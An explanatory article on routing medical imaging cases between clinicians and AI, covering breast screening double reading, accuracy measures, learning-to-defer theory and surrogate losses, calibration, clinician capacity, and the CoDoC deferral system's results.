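# Routing medical cases between clinicians and AI: deferral and triage by difficulty

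## What does it mean to route cases between clinicians and AI?

Routing in medicine means deciding, for each case, who makes a judgement: a clinician, several clinicians, an AI system, or a clinician with AI advice. Much of the evidence on routing comes from breast cancer screening, where radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) from large numbers of women without symptoms.

Suppose a woman of 58 has one such examination, and the screening unit takes two images of each breast. One image shows a faint patch of denser tissue, which could be a small tumour or ordinary tissue that overlaps in the picture.

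A radiologist working alone studies the patch, compares it with the woman's earlier mammograms, and either clears her or asks for further tests. With AI assistance, the radiologist also sees a program's output, typically an outline around the patch and a score for how suspicious it looks. The radiologist still decides, but the score may change the decision, for better or worse. If the AI works alone, the program compares its score with a cutoff set in advance, and no one reviews the result. Routing adds a rule for choosing among these options. Under such a rule, the woman might be cleared automatically if her score is very low, while her images would go to one radiologist if the score is middling and to two if it is high.

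Such a rule can help because an AI that is more accurate than doctors on average may still be less accurate on some cases. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) examines photographs of the back of the eye that doctors and an AI had graded for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Doctors were wrong on roughly 5.5% of the images and the AI on 4%, but the AI's errors were clustered. It made none on roughly 40% of the images, while on about 5% the doctors were less likely to err. The paper calculates from the stored grades that giving the AI only some of the images, and using the doctors' freed time for extra opinions on the rest, would lower the error rate to roughly 3.5%. No doctor worked under the rule.

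### How European breast screening works

Screening programmes already route cases among humans. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading rather than reading by one radiologist, with a further review when the two readers disagree.

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) describe BreastScreen Norway in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. The programme invites women aged 50 to 69 for screening every two years. Two radiologists read each examination independently and score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both radiologists score both breasts 1, the screen is negative. If either scores a breast 2 or higher, the examination goes to consensus, where the two discuss it and consult a third radiologist if they cannot agree. They then either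 recall the woman for further tests or dismiss the finding, which also counts as a negative screen. In the programme's first 20 years, about 7% of examinations went to consensus and 3.8% led to recall.

Recall detected 5.9 cancers per 1,000 examinations. Another 1.8 per 1,000 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next round. The Norwegian definition also includes cancers that appear more than six months after a recall that found nothing. Interval cancers are a programme's closest measure of the cancers it missed, but they overstate the readers' mistakes. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which radiologists looked back at the earlier mammograms and could see 20–25% of the interval cancers. Many of the others had presumably grown since the screen or never showed on it.

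A second reader catches cancers that the first one misses. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* analysed 99,013 screens in which neither reader saw the other's verdict. The first radiologist's recalls found 616 cancers. The second radiologist's additional recalls found 82 more, but also included 530 women whose tests found no cancer. In Norway, Martiniussen and colleagues found that 23% of screen-detected cancers had a normal score from one of the two radiologists. Consensus also misses some cancers, as radiologists had discussed and dismissed 117 of the 911 women who later had interval cancers.

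"Standard double reading", which AI is usually compared against, varies somewhat between services. Among five British services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, three sent only disagreements to arbitration, two sent every proposed recall, and only one of the five blinded its readers.

All of this takes a lot of labour. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, describes screening programmes with a shortage of radiologists, who interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. This workload explains the interest in rules that reduce the human time spent on some women's mammograms.

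### Measuring a reader, or a rule

The accuracy measures are easiest to see on an invented programme that screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 48 | 300 | 348 |
| Not recalled | 12 | 9,640 | 9,652 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls, here 48 of 60, or 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall, 9,640 of 9,940, or 97%. The false-positive rate is the share of women without cancer whom it recalls, 300 of 9,940, or 3%, although screening papers often divide by all women screened instead. Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer, 48 of 348, or about 14%. Accuracy, the share of all women whom the programme classifies correctly, is nearly useless in screening because a reader who never recalled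 anybody would score 99.4%.

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that sensitivity and specificity are generally treated as stable for a given test, while predictive value changes with how common the disease is. Routing changes how common the disease is in each stream, so it also changes predictive value. Suppose a rule moves 1,000 of the 10,000 examinations into a high-risk stream, and 40 of the 60 cancers go with them. A radiologist with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity in both streams would have a positive predictive value of about 53% in the high-risk stream and about 6% in the other.

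A programme may want a new method that saves work even if it finds no more cancers, provided it is not much worse. A noninferiority trial tests whether a method meets that condition. As *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* explains, investigators fix a margin beforehand, compute a confidence interval for the comparison, and conclude noninferiority only if the unfavourable end of the interval stays inside the margin. If the margin is 20% more interval cancers, the interval for the ratio must stay below 1.2. Two groups of 10,000 women with 12 interval cancers each would give a ratio of 1.0, but the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.45 to 2.2, so the trial would be inconclusive. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* notes that authors have sometimes described inconclusive results as noninferior.

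This is why the trials have to be so large. Sweden's MASAI trial of AI-supported mammography assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report an interval-cancer ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is just inside the 20% margin, and the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

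### Risk, confidence, difficulty and the effect of advice

Discussions of routing by "difficulty" tend to run together four quantities.

The risk of disease is the probability that this woman has cancer. An AI's risk score estimates that probability, or at least ranks women by it.

The AI's confidence is how strongly its output favors one answer over another. If *m* is the estimated probability of disease, a simple measure of uncertainty is *m*(1 − *m*). It peaks at 0.25 when *m* is 0.5 and falls to about 0.01 when *m* is 0.01 or 0.99, so the AI counts as equally confident whether it is nearly sure that disease is present or nearly sure that it is absent. Raghu and colleagues used this measure as their simplest routing signal. They also point out that neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so disease may be much more or less common than the estimated probabilities imply, and a confident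 output can be wrong.

A case's difficulty for humans is the share of clinicians who would get it wrong unaided. Measuring this requires a panel of clinicians to read the same cases. For *Using Radiomics-Based Machine Learning to Create Targeted Test Sets*, groups of 20 and 16 radiologists each read the same 60 cases. Cases without disease can also be difficult. *Global Radiomic Features from Mammography for Predicting Difficult-To-Interpret Normal Cases* examines mammograms of healthy breasts that are hard to recognize as healthy. These cases matter a great deal because about 99.5% of screening cases are normal.

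Finally, the clinician's accuracy can change when the AI's advice is on the screen. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, reproduce two examples from a reading experiment with 14 radiologists. In one, four of the 14 recalled a woman with cancer when they read unaided, and 11 did with AI support. In the other, 12 recalled a healthy woman unaided, and seven did with support. Both changes are improvements, but two examples are too few to show how often advice helps, and it can also hurt. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews small or non-randomised studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

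An obvious large cancer shows how the four come apart. Its risk is very high and the AI's output is confident, yet the case is easy, and advice changes nothing because practically every radiologist would recall the woman anyway. A rule that sends high-risk examinations to two radiologists would spend double effort on it. Some other invented cases:

| Examination | Risk score | AI's confidence | Difficulty for a radiologist | Effect of showing the score |
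|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious large cancer | 0.98 | High | Low | None |
| Clear, healthy breast | 0.02 | High | Low | None |
| Healthy breast with confusing overlap of tissue | 0.04 | High | High | Helps: prevents a needless recall |
| Faint cancer that the AI misses | 0.04 | High | High | Hurts: reassures wrongly |
| Doubtful cluster of calcium specks | 0.50 | Low | Moderate | Unclear |

A confusing scan of a healthy breast and a scan of a cancer the AI missed can have the same score, confidence and difficulty. The AI's advice has opposite effects on the two cases because it is right about the first and wrong about the second, but nobody knows whether the AI is right when a case has to be routed.

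Real examinations show similar mismatches. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial system on Norwegian images with known outcomes. Of the 5,977 cancers that screening had found, 107 were among the 70% of examinations the system scored lowest, yet both radiologists had rated 12 of those 107 as suspicious, with a score of 3 or higher. The system also placed 344 women who went on to have interval cancers in the top 3% of scores, and both radiologists had scored 226 of them as normal. Those 226 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the system gave one score per examination and the researchers could not check whether it had responded to the spot where the cancer later appeared.

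Suppose a radiologist working alone is right on 70% of a certain kind of case, and when shown the AI's answer she adopts it half the time, regardless of whether it is correct. If the AI is right on 90% of these cases, her accuracy rises to 80%. If the AI is right on 50%, her accuracy falls to 60%. The change is the AI's accuracy minus hers, multiplied by the rate at which she adopts its answer. Real clinicians do better than this if they can spot bad advice, and worse if they adopt it most often when it is wrong. Even this simple model shows that knowing how hard a case is for clinicians is not enough to decide who should get advice. Clinicians have the most to gain on hard cases, but the AI may be less accurate on those cases too.

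### Three families of routing rule

Deferral on confidence sends the cases the AI is uncertain about to a clinician. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a version with two cutoffs. The AI labels an examination normal if its score is below the lower cutoff and suspicious if its score is above the upper one. A suspicious label triggers a "safety net", a warning meant to stop a radiologist from missing a cancer. The radiologist reads the examinations in between without seeing the AI's classification. This division is meant to improve accuracy, because each party handles the cases it does best, and to reduce workload. Withholding the AI's classification on uncertain cases should also protect the radiologist from its least reliable advice. But the rule does not catch mistakes the AI makes with confidence,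 and it does not account for how likely the clinician is to be wrong, which also affects who should handle a case.

Triage on a risk score sorts examinations by suspicion and gives each group a different amount of human reading. In MASAI, one radiologist read examinations with low and intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. For low scores, triage resembles deferral on confidence, because a very low score is also a confident one. For high scores the two methods differ, because triage gives the most human reading to a score of 0.98 even though it is as confident as one of 0.02. This makes sense if the aim is to save labour on the large healthy majority and use some of it on the examinations most likely to show cancer. Triage does not by itself protect radiologists from bad AI advice. In MASAI, they read with the AI's help, because it was used for detection support as well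 as sorting.

Review triggered by disagreement happens after the humans have read the case. Norway's consensus meeting works this way with two radiologists and no AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study extended this rule by sending any examination above a set AI risk score to the consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had selected it. The radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, so the AI could not bias their first judgement. This approach can catch cancers that both radiologists missed, but it adds work because both still read every examination and the consensus meeting gets longer. A programme can offset some of that work by letting the AI replace one of the two readers.

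Saving labour is the easiest of these aims to check, because a programme can count the readings. Protection from bad advice is much harder to check. If AI advice helps on some cases and hurts on others, the most important question in designing these rules is whether a rule can tell them apart beforehand. The eye-photograph study gives some reason to think it can. Raghu and colleagues trained separate models to predict the AI's errors and the doctors' errors. Routing on those predictions beat routing on the AI's uncertainty alone, and routing on the true error rates did better still. But those errors came from doctors and AI working separately. The same researchers thought it would be difficult to model in advance how a doctor's answer changes after seeing the AI's, and they built their main result so as not to depend on it.

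## When should a case go to the clinician and when to the AI?

The oldest mathematical answer to this question covers only the machine. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes when a pattern-recognition system should answer and when it should abstain, or "reject" the input. Rejecting more inputs leaves fewer errors among the remaining answers, and Chow's rule gives the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate.

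Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a penalty of *c*. If the AI assigns probability *a* to its top-ranked diagnosis, that diagnosis is wrong with probability 1 − *a*, so the expected penalty for answering is 1 − *a*. The AI should therefore answer only if 1 − *a* is less than *c*, which means *a* must be above 1 − *c*.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which an abstention cost of 0.2 puts the cutoff at 0.80. An AI that looks for cancer would report it when the probability of cancer is above 0.80, report no cancer when it is below 0.20, and abstain in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the AI only has to be right about which side of the cutoff a case falls on. A service that cannot put a figure on the abstention cost can set a limit instead. *Machine Learning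 with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, describes methods that start from the largest share of cases on which a service will let the AI abstain, or from the highest error rate it will accept.

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty *c* to every rejected case, whether the person who then reads it is nearly certain to get it right or no better than a coin toss. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer as the remedy in *Predict Responsibly*. They proved that rejection is the special case of deferral in which the human has the same expected loss on every case. In their example, a model detects melanoma but does badly on melanomas without pigment. A confidence rule passes those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. On illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should defer more readily than its own confidence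 would suggest.

### The optimal deferral rule

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best possible rule for this setting. Each case has an input *x* (the image and whatever else the AI receives), a true answer *y* and a clinician's answer *m*. A router sends each case to either the AI or the clinician, and the loss is 1 if the chosen party is wrong and 0 if it is right.

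The router decides each case separately, so it minimises the total loss by taking the cheaper option every time. Let *h* be the probability that the clinician is right on this case, and let *c* now be the cost of asking. If the AI decides, the expected loss is 1 − *a*. If the clinician decides, it is 1 − *h* + *c*. Deferring is therefore better when

*h* − *c* > *a*.

The case should go to the clinician when the clinician's chance of being right, minus the penalty for asking, exceeds the AI's highest class probability. When the two are equal, both options have the same expected loss, and Mozannar and Sontag's version defers to the clinician.

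The probability *h* depends only on the AI's inputs. A radiologist may also have the woman's earlier mammograms or medical history, and Mozannar and Sontag allow for such side information. The router cannot use it, so *h* is an average over all women with the same inputs. Some of their cases will be easy for the radiologist and others hard, and no router that uses only those inputs can tell them apart.

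Three invented cases show how the rule differs from a plain confidence cutoff of 0.80. Asking the clinician is free here.

| Case | AI's probability of being right | Clinician's probability of being right | Cutoff of 0.80 sends it to | Optimal rule sends it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | AI | AI |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | Clinician | AI |
| C | 0.85 | 0.97 | AI | Clinician |

The cutoff wrongly sends B cases to the clinician, who is less accurate on them than the AI even though the AI's confidence is low. It also leaves C cases with the AI, whose confidence is fairly high, when the clinician is nearly always right. Given 100 cases of each kind, the cutoff would produce 60 errors (5 on A, 40 on B and 15 on C). That is worse than sending every case to the AI, which would produce 50, or to the clinician, which would produce 53. The optimal rule would produce 38.

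Moving the cutoff doesn't solve the problem, because the AI is less confident on B than on C, and any cutoff that sends C to the clinician also sends B. The best cutoff, between 0.85 and 0.95, still produces 48 errors.

A cost for asking the clinician can affect only where case C goes. The clinician's advantage on that case is 0.12, so it should stay with the AI if asking costs more than 12% of the cost of an error.

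Counting all errors equally suits screening poorly, because a missed cancer is much worse than a needless recall. For example, an examination might have a 4% probability of cancer, and a radiologist might have 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity on such examinations. If the AI clears the woman, it is wrong 4% of the time. The radiologist is wrong about 3.7% of the time, mostly through needless recalls, so with equal weights even a very small penalty for asking her would leave the case with the AI. If a missed cancer instead counts as much as 50 needless recalls, the expected loss, measured in needless recalls, is 2 for clearing the woman automatically, 0.96 for recalling her automatically, and about 0.43 for asking the radiologist. The case should then go to the radiologist unless her time on it is worth more than about half a needless recall. Mozannar and Sontag's general formula allows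 such weights because it lets the loss from each decision depend on the case, the true diagnosis and the answer given. Someone still has to choose the weight of 50, and that choice can matter more than the algorithm.

### How a model learns the rule

Nobody knows *a* or *h* for a real case, so a model has to estimate them, or at least learn which is larger, from past cases with known *x*, *y* and *m*.

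Neural networks cannot learn by directly minimizing the number of system errors on those past cases. Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. A small step usually changes no decisions, so the error count stays the same until a case switches between right and wrong. The count therefore gives no indication of which direction is better, and trying every combination of weights would take far too long.

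Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the true loss, which counts errors. A good surrogate is consistent, which means that the model that minimises it also makes the decisions that minimise the true loss, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more class. A model for breast screening would have three outputs: cancer, no cancer and defer. A standard function called the softmax turns the three raw scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Write *p*(*k*) for the share of output *k*. The loss on one training case is

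−log *p*(*y*) − [*m* = *y*] × log *p*(defer),

where the square bracket equals 1 if the clinician was right and 0 if not.

The term −log *p*(*y*) is the ordinary loss for training a classifier. It is 0 when the true diagnosis has a share of 1, and it grows without limit as that share approaches 0. The term with the bracket does the same for the defer output, but only on cases the clinician got right. Because all the shares must add up to 1, raising either the defer output or the true diagnosis in those cases leaves less for the other. On cases the clinician got wrong, the term with the bracket is 0, and training lowers the defer output as it raises the true diagnosis.

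Over many similar cases, the share of each diagnosis settles at its true probability divided by 1 + *h*, and the share of the defer output settles at *h* divided by 1 + *h*. All the shares have the same denominator, so the defer output is the largest exactly when *h* is larger than *a*, which is the optimal rule when asking carries no penalty. In case C the shares would be 0.43 for the top diagnosis, 0.08 for the other and 0.49 for deferral, so the model defers. In case B they would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, so it answers. To include a penalty for asking, or to treat some errors as worse than others, Mozannar and Sontag weight each output by how far its penalty is below the largest penalty among the options.

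Consistency is a limited guarantee because it assumes a model that can represent any function. In *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), Mao, Mohri and colleagues objected that no real family of models can do this, and that the guarantee holds only in the limit, with no rate of convergence. They instead proved bounds for specific families of models. For the common logistic loss, when the family contains the best possible solution, the bound on the system's excess error shrinks with the square root of the excess surrogate loss, so bringing the surrogate loss 100 times closer to its minimum tightens the bound only tenfold. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Mao, Mohri and Zhong derived surrogates with stronger guarantees for a router that chooses between two parties and, under further assumptions, among more than two.

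### Training the AI and the router together or in two stages

Mozannar and Sontag use a surrogate loss to train the AI and the router together, so the AI can specialise in the cases the clinician finds hard. In their example, the clinician is always right on the larger of two patient groups, and the AI can only separate sick from healthy with a straight line. A single line for all patients fits neither group well. If the router sends the larger group to the clinician, the AI can fit its line to the smaller group and do well there.

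They simulated 200 random versions of this situation. Joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training the AI and a model of the clinician separately and then comparing their confidence, but only after they changed the surrogate loss so that the AI ignored the diagnosis on every case the clinician had got right. With the original surrogate, joint training matched the separate models. However, a system that perfectly minimizes the altered loss defers whenever the clinician is right more than half the time, so it would send case B to the clinician even though the AI is better.

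Joint training may also need less data, because it fits one network instead of two. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a human who recognised five classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the joint system was right on 70.1% of the test images, compared with 62.3% for the separate models. On chest X-rays, they simulated a radiologist who was always right if the image showed a support device and right 70% of the time otherwise. They measured how well each system ranked sick patients above healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The joint system's best results exceeded those of the separate models by 0.016 to 0.043 across five findings. The simulated radiologist's strengths followed a simple pattern that a network could learn, and the strengths of real radiologists may be harder to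 learn.

A hospital often can't train the AI because it buys a finished product, which the manufacturer may not allow it to change. Even for an owner who may retrain a large model, doing so can take weeks or months of computing, as Mao and colleagues point out. An AI trained jointly may also do poorly on the cases it learned to hand over, which is a problem when no clinician is free to take them.

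Two-stage training leaves the AI as it is and trains only the router. For each training case, Mao and colleagues' loss has one term for the AI and one for each clinician. The AI's term counts only if the AI was right, and pushes the router to leave the case with the AI. Clinician *j*'s term is weighted by 1 − *c*ⱼ, where *c*ⱼ is the penalty for using that clinician on that case. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the router learns to favour clinician *j* only on cases that clinician got right. CoDoC, a deferral system for medical imaging, also works with a fixed AI. A fixed AI cannot get better at the cases the hospital's clinicians find hard, whereas joint training allows this specialisation.

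Most of this research has used simulated clinicians. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested two-stage deferral on 324 chest X-rays read by real radiologists. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of the labels and the radiologists on 91.9%. The best router that chose between them also reached 92.0%, no better than leaving every case to the AI. Sun and colleagues suspect the dataset was too small and the router had learned accidental patterns in it.

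The result is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that the best rule is no worse than either party. How much better it can be depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose the AI and the radiologists each err on 8% of labels. If they always err on the same ones, no router can help. With independent errors, both are wrong on only 0.64% of labels, and a router that always chose the correct party when there was one would err only on those. A real router falls well short of that because it has to predict errors from the image.

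Sun and colleagues also tried a version that could send the AI's answer along with the case. In that version, a small network trained to predict who would be right beat one trained on Mao and colleagues' surrogate. Evidently, we can't tell from proofs about ideal conditions which loss will work best on a few hundred images.

### Getting the clinicians' answers

Learning to defer requires both a clinician's answer and the correct answer for each training case. Screening programmes with independent double reading already have such records. Elsewhere, hospitals would have to pay clinicians to read old cases.

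For training a router, the number of cases matters less than the number of the clinician's mistakes among them. Mozannar and Sontag's bound on the error of a learned system includes a term that shrinks only as the training data includes more of those mistakes. If one reader had read all 10,000 women's scans in the earlier invented programme, the record would contain 312 mistakes, only 12 of them missed cancers. The router would have only those 12 examples from which to learn which cancers this reader misses.

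When clinicians have read only some of the cases, a model can predict the missing readings. The surrogate uses only whether the clinician was right, so Mozannar and Sontag trained a model to predict this from the cases with human answers, then applied it to the rest. They tested the method on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with human answers for about 5,000 images and none for another 50,000. Their system was right on 96.3% of test images, compared with 95.1% for separately trained confidence models. However, it sent 48% of the images to the human, while the confidence-based system sent 21%. That is a lot of extra human work for a gain of 1.2 percentage points, although neither system was designed to limit it. The predicted answers may also be wrong, and any pattern in the clinician's errors that the first model misses will also be missing from the router's training.

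### Getting probabilities that can be compared

Poor calibration, in which the AI's stated probabilities do not match how often it is right, harms the deferral rule more than Chow's rule. Chow's rule works as long as each case falls on the correct side of one fixed cutoff, while the deferral rule compares two estimates that may be close together. If the AI's 0.95 in case A should be 0.88, the case should go to the clinician, whose probability of being right is 0.90.

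Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate can make the right decision without giving a usable estimate of *h*, the probability that the clinician is correct. The ideal defer share is *h*/(1 + *h*), so dividing the defer share by 1 minus itself recovers *h*. But the defer share can exceed 0.5 in training, and the recovered *h* is then greater than 1. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) showed that the method is not calibrated for the clinician's correctness. It replaced the shared softmax with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class and for deferral. This version gave calibrated probabilities and was about as accurate as the original, and often more accurate, on tasks that included diagnosing skin lesions.

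Temperature scaling is a simpler repair for an AI that is already in place. It divides the model's raw scores by one constant chosen on held-out cases. This can correct general overconfidence, but it doesn't change the ranking of cases on a two-class task. The hospital has to keep the held-out cases out of training, and calibrating *h* also requires clinicians' answers on them.

### Choosing among several clinicians

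With several clinicians, the rule compares the AI's probability of being right with each clinician's probability minus a penalty for using that clinician's time. Suppose the AI has a 0.86 chance of being right on a case. A general radiologist has a 0.88 chance and a penalty of 0.01, for a net value of 0.87. A breast specialist has a 0.95 chance and a penalty of 0.05, for a net value of 0.90, so the specialist should read the case. If the specialist's penalty rises to 0.09 in a busy week, her net value falls to 0.86 and the general radiologist should read it instead.

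To learn when to defer and to which clinician, the model has a separate defer output for each clinician. The surrogate loss used to train it includes a term for each of these outputs that counts only when that clinician was right. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* derives a softmax version of this loss and a version with separate yes-or-no classifiers, and studies how well each estimates every clinician's chance of being right.

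Routing among several clinicians requires many more readings, because the router must learn each person's strengths. In the X-ray data that Sun and colleagues used, different combinations of up to ten radiologists had read different images. Training a router for each radiologist would have left too few images for each one, so they pooled the readings into one average radiologist. Pooling gives the router more images to learn from but removes the differences between clinicians that multi-clinician routing is meant to use. Madras and colleagues thought pooled data could still be useful, because people tend to make similar mistakes, so a router trained on some clinicians might work for others. This would help a department whose staff changes often, since a router trained on specific individuals has no data on a new arrival.

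### Staying within the clinicians' capacity

A rule that defers every case on which the clinician is better may defer more cases than the clinicians can read. Mozannar and Sontag therefore ranked cases by the model's defer score minus its highest diagnosis score, and deferred from the top until they reached a set share. A screening unit could do the same with each day's examinations. A service that must decide each case as it arrives has to set a cutoff from past data instead, and accept that on some days it will defer more cases than planned.

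With reliable estimates of *h* and *a*, the best use of the clinician's limited time is to defer the cases with the largest gain, *h* − *a*. The minimum gain required for deferral is raised until the clinician has time for all the deferred cases. Accuracy falls because the AI then keeps some cases that the clinician would have read better. For an ideally trained model, Mozannar and Sontag's score ranks cases by the ratio of *h* to *a* instead, so the order can differ. It would put a case with probabilities of 0.60 for the clinician and 0.50 for the AI ahead of case C, with 0.97 and 0.85, although deferring C prevents more errors on average.

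Clinicians also differ in how many cases they can take, and a router may send nearly everything to the best reader. *DeferredSeg* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that outlines structures in medical images and assigns each pixel to the AI or to one of several experts. Its training loss includes a penalty for overloading some experts and neglecting others. Such a penalty can send work to a less accurate reader to balance the load. Because it acts during training, a change in the staff schedule may also require a new router.

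The cost of asking changes too, for example when a specialist is busy or a case is urgent. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* that existing methods typically optimise for one objective and do not directly support such changes. Their method learns to predict the outcome of each available choice, then applies the current costs without retraining. A hospital with separate, calibrated estimates of *h* and *a* can do a simpler version by subtracting the current cost from *h*.

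### The assumption behind the rule

All of this assumes that sending a case to a clinician does not change how accurately they judge it. Madras and colleagues treat the human as a fixed black box. In Mozannar and Sontag's model, the clinician's answer depends on the case and the correct answer, not on the router.

A radiologist may well perform differently under routing, because she reads a different mix of cases, may know why they came to her, and may see the AI's output. Gao and colleagues note that many theories treat human answers as independent of how the AI's advice is presented, despite experimental evidence that presentation matters. They cite an experiment in which people could do better when they were told that the AI had deferred a case to them but were not shown its prediction. In other settings, this could make people do worse.

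In case C, deferring to the clinician is worthwhile only while her accuracy on the cases she receives stays above 0.85. Her estimated accuracy of 0.97 comes from when she read every case, and we cannot determine from those records how accurate she will be once a router chooses her cases.

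## How well has confidence-based deferral worked in medical imaging?

Most imaging studies of deferral rely on the assumption just described, because they reuse answers that clinicians gave in ordinary practice. The best-known example is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which researchers at Google and DeepMind published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. The preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), presented it as an add-on for a finished AI.

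### How CoDoC finds its deferral band

CoDoC learns from past cases, using the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis, which comes from a biopsy or another follow-up test. It never uses the image. From these records, it estimates the range of scores where clinicians do better than the AI.

The hospital first sets the score above which the AI reports disease, and a weight λ for sensitivity relative to specificity. CoDoC aims to maximise λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity. For each score, it uses an "advantage function" to estimate how much that total would rise if the clinician took over the cases with that score, and it defers wherever the estimate is positive. Below the cutoff, the AI would clear every woman, so deferring helps when the clinician catches a cancer and hurts when she recalls a healthy woman. Above the cutoff, the AI would recall every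 woman, so deferring helps when the clinician clears a healthy woman and hurts when she misses a cancer.

Suppose a hospital has records of 100 women with cancer and 10,000 without. Its AI recalls women who score 0.6 or more, and the hospital gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, so finding one more cancer offsets 100 needless recalls. The last two columns of this invented example show the net gain from deferring, in percentage points of sensitivity plus specificity, and the resulting route.

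| AI score | Women with cancer (clinician recalls) | Healthy women (clinician recalls) | Gain from deferring | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 5 (1) | 7,000 (140) | −0.4 | AI clears |
| 0.2–0.4 | 10 (5) | 2,000 (80) | +4.2 | Clinician |
| 0.4–0.6 | 15 (9) | 600 (60) | +8.4 | Clinician |
| 0.6–0.8 | 20 (18) | 350 (70) | +0.8 | Clinician |
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 (46) | 50 (20) | −3.7 | AI recalls |

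The deferral band runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and contains about 30% of the women. The AI alone would have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 96.0%, and the clinician alone would have 79% and 96.3%. Together they reach a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 97.4%.

Real records contain too few cancers to fill such a table reliably. Leibig and colleagues had searched directly for the pair of cutoffs that worked best on past cases, but with little data many pairs do equally well, and the choice among them is arbitrary. CoDoC instead smooths the data with kernel density estimation, which replaces each case with a small hump centred on its score and adds the humps together. The edges of the band are the scores where the smoothed advantage curve crosses zero. The researchers chose the amount of smoothing on separate validation cases. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets,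 and CoDoC did better on a small one.

Because CoDoC sees only the score, it is a coarse version of the optimal deferral rule, which could also use the image.

### Results on stored cases

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. CoDoC learned its band from 12,169 other UK cases, including 243 cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC, when deferring to the programme's usual double reading, produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading of every case, at the same false-negative rate. Human readings fell by 66%, from 2.1 to 0.7 per examination. The 25% figure may be slightly too high, since the specificities in the preprint, 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% for CoDoC, imply a reduction of about 20%.

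The table gives sensitivity and specificity for this test and four others, with CoDoC tuned to improve specificity.

| Test | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK breast screening, double reading | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US community screening centre | 50.0% / 88.0% | 48.3% / 86.3% | 50.0% / 91.2% |
| New York hospital | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
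| Tuberculosis, AI product 3 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, AI product 5 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

The preprint also claims that CoDoC with a single reader beat double reading while using 15% of one reader's workload. Its specificity, 96.5%, was slightly higher than that of double reading, but its sensitivity was 64.4% against 67.6%, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. The study's noninferiority margin was five percentage points, which is wide for missed cancers.

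The AI had not been trained on the population at the US community centre, and its accuracy dropped there. CoDoC used local data from 8,783 examinations, with 139 cancers, to set its band. It still improved on both the AI and the radiologists while roughly halving the number of human readings. This suggests that when an AI is less accurate on a hospital's patients, the hospital can partly compensate by using local data to reset when to rely on it.

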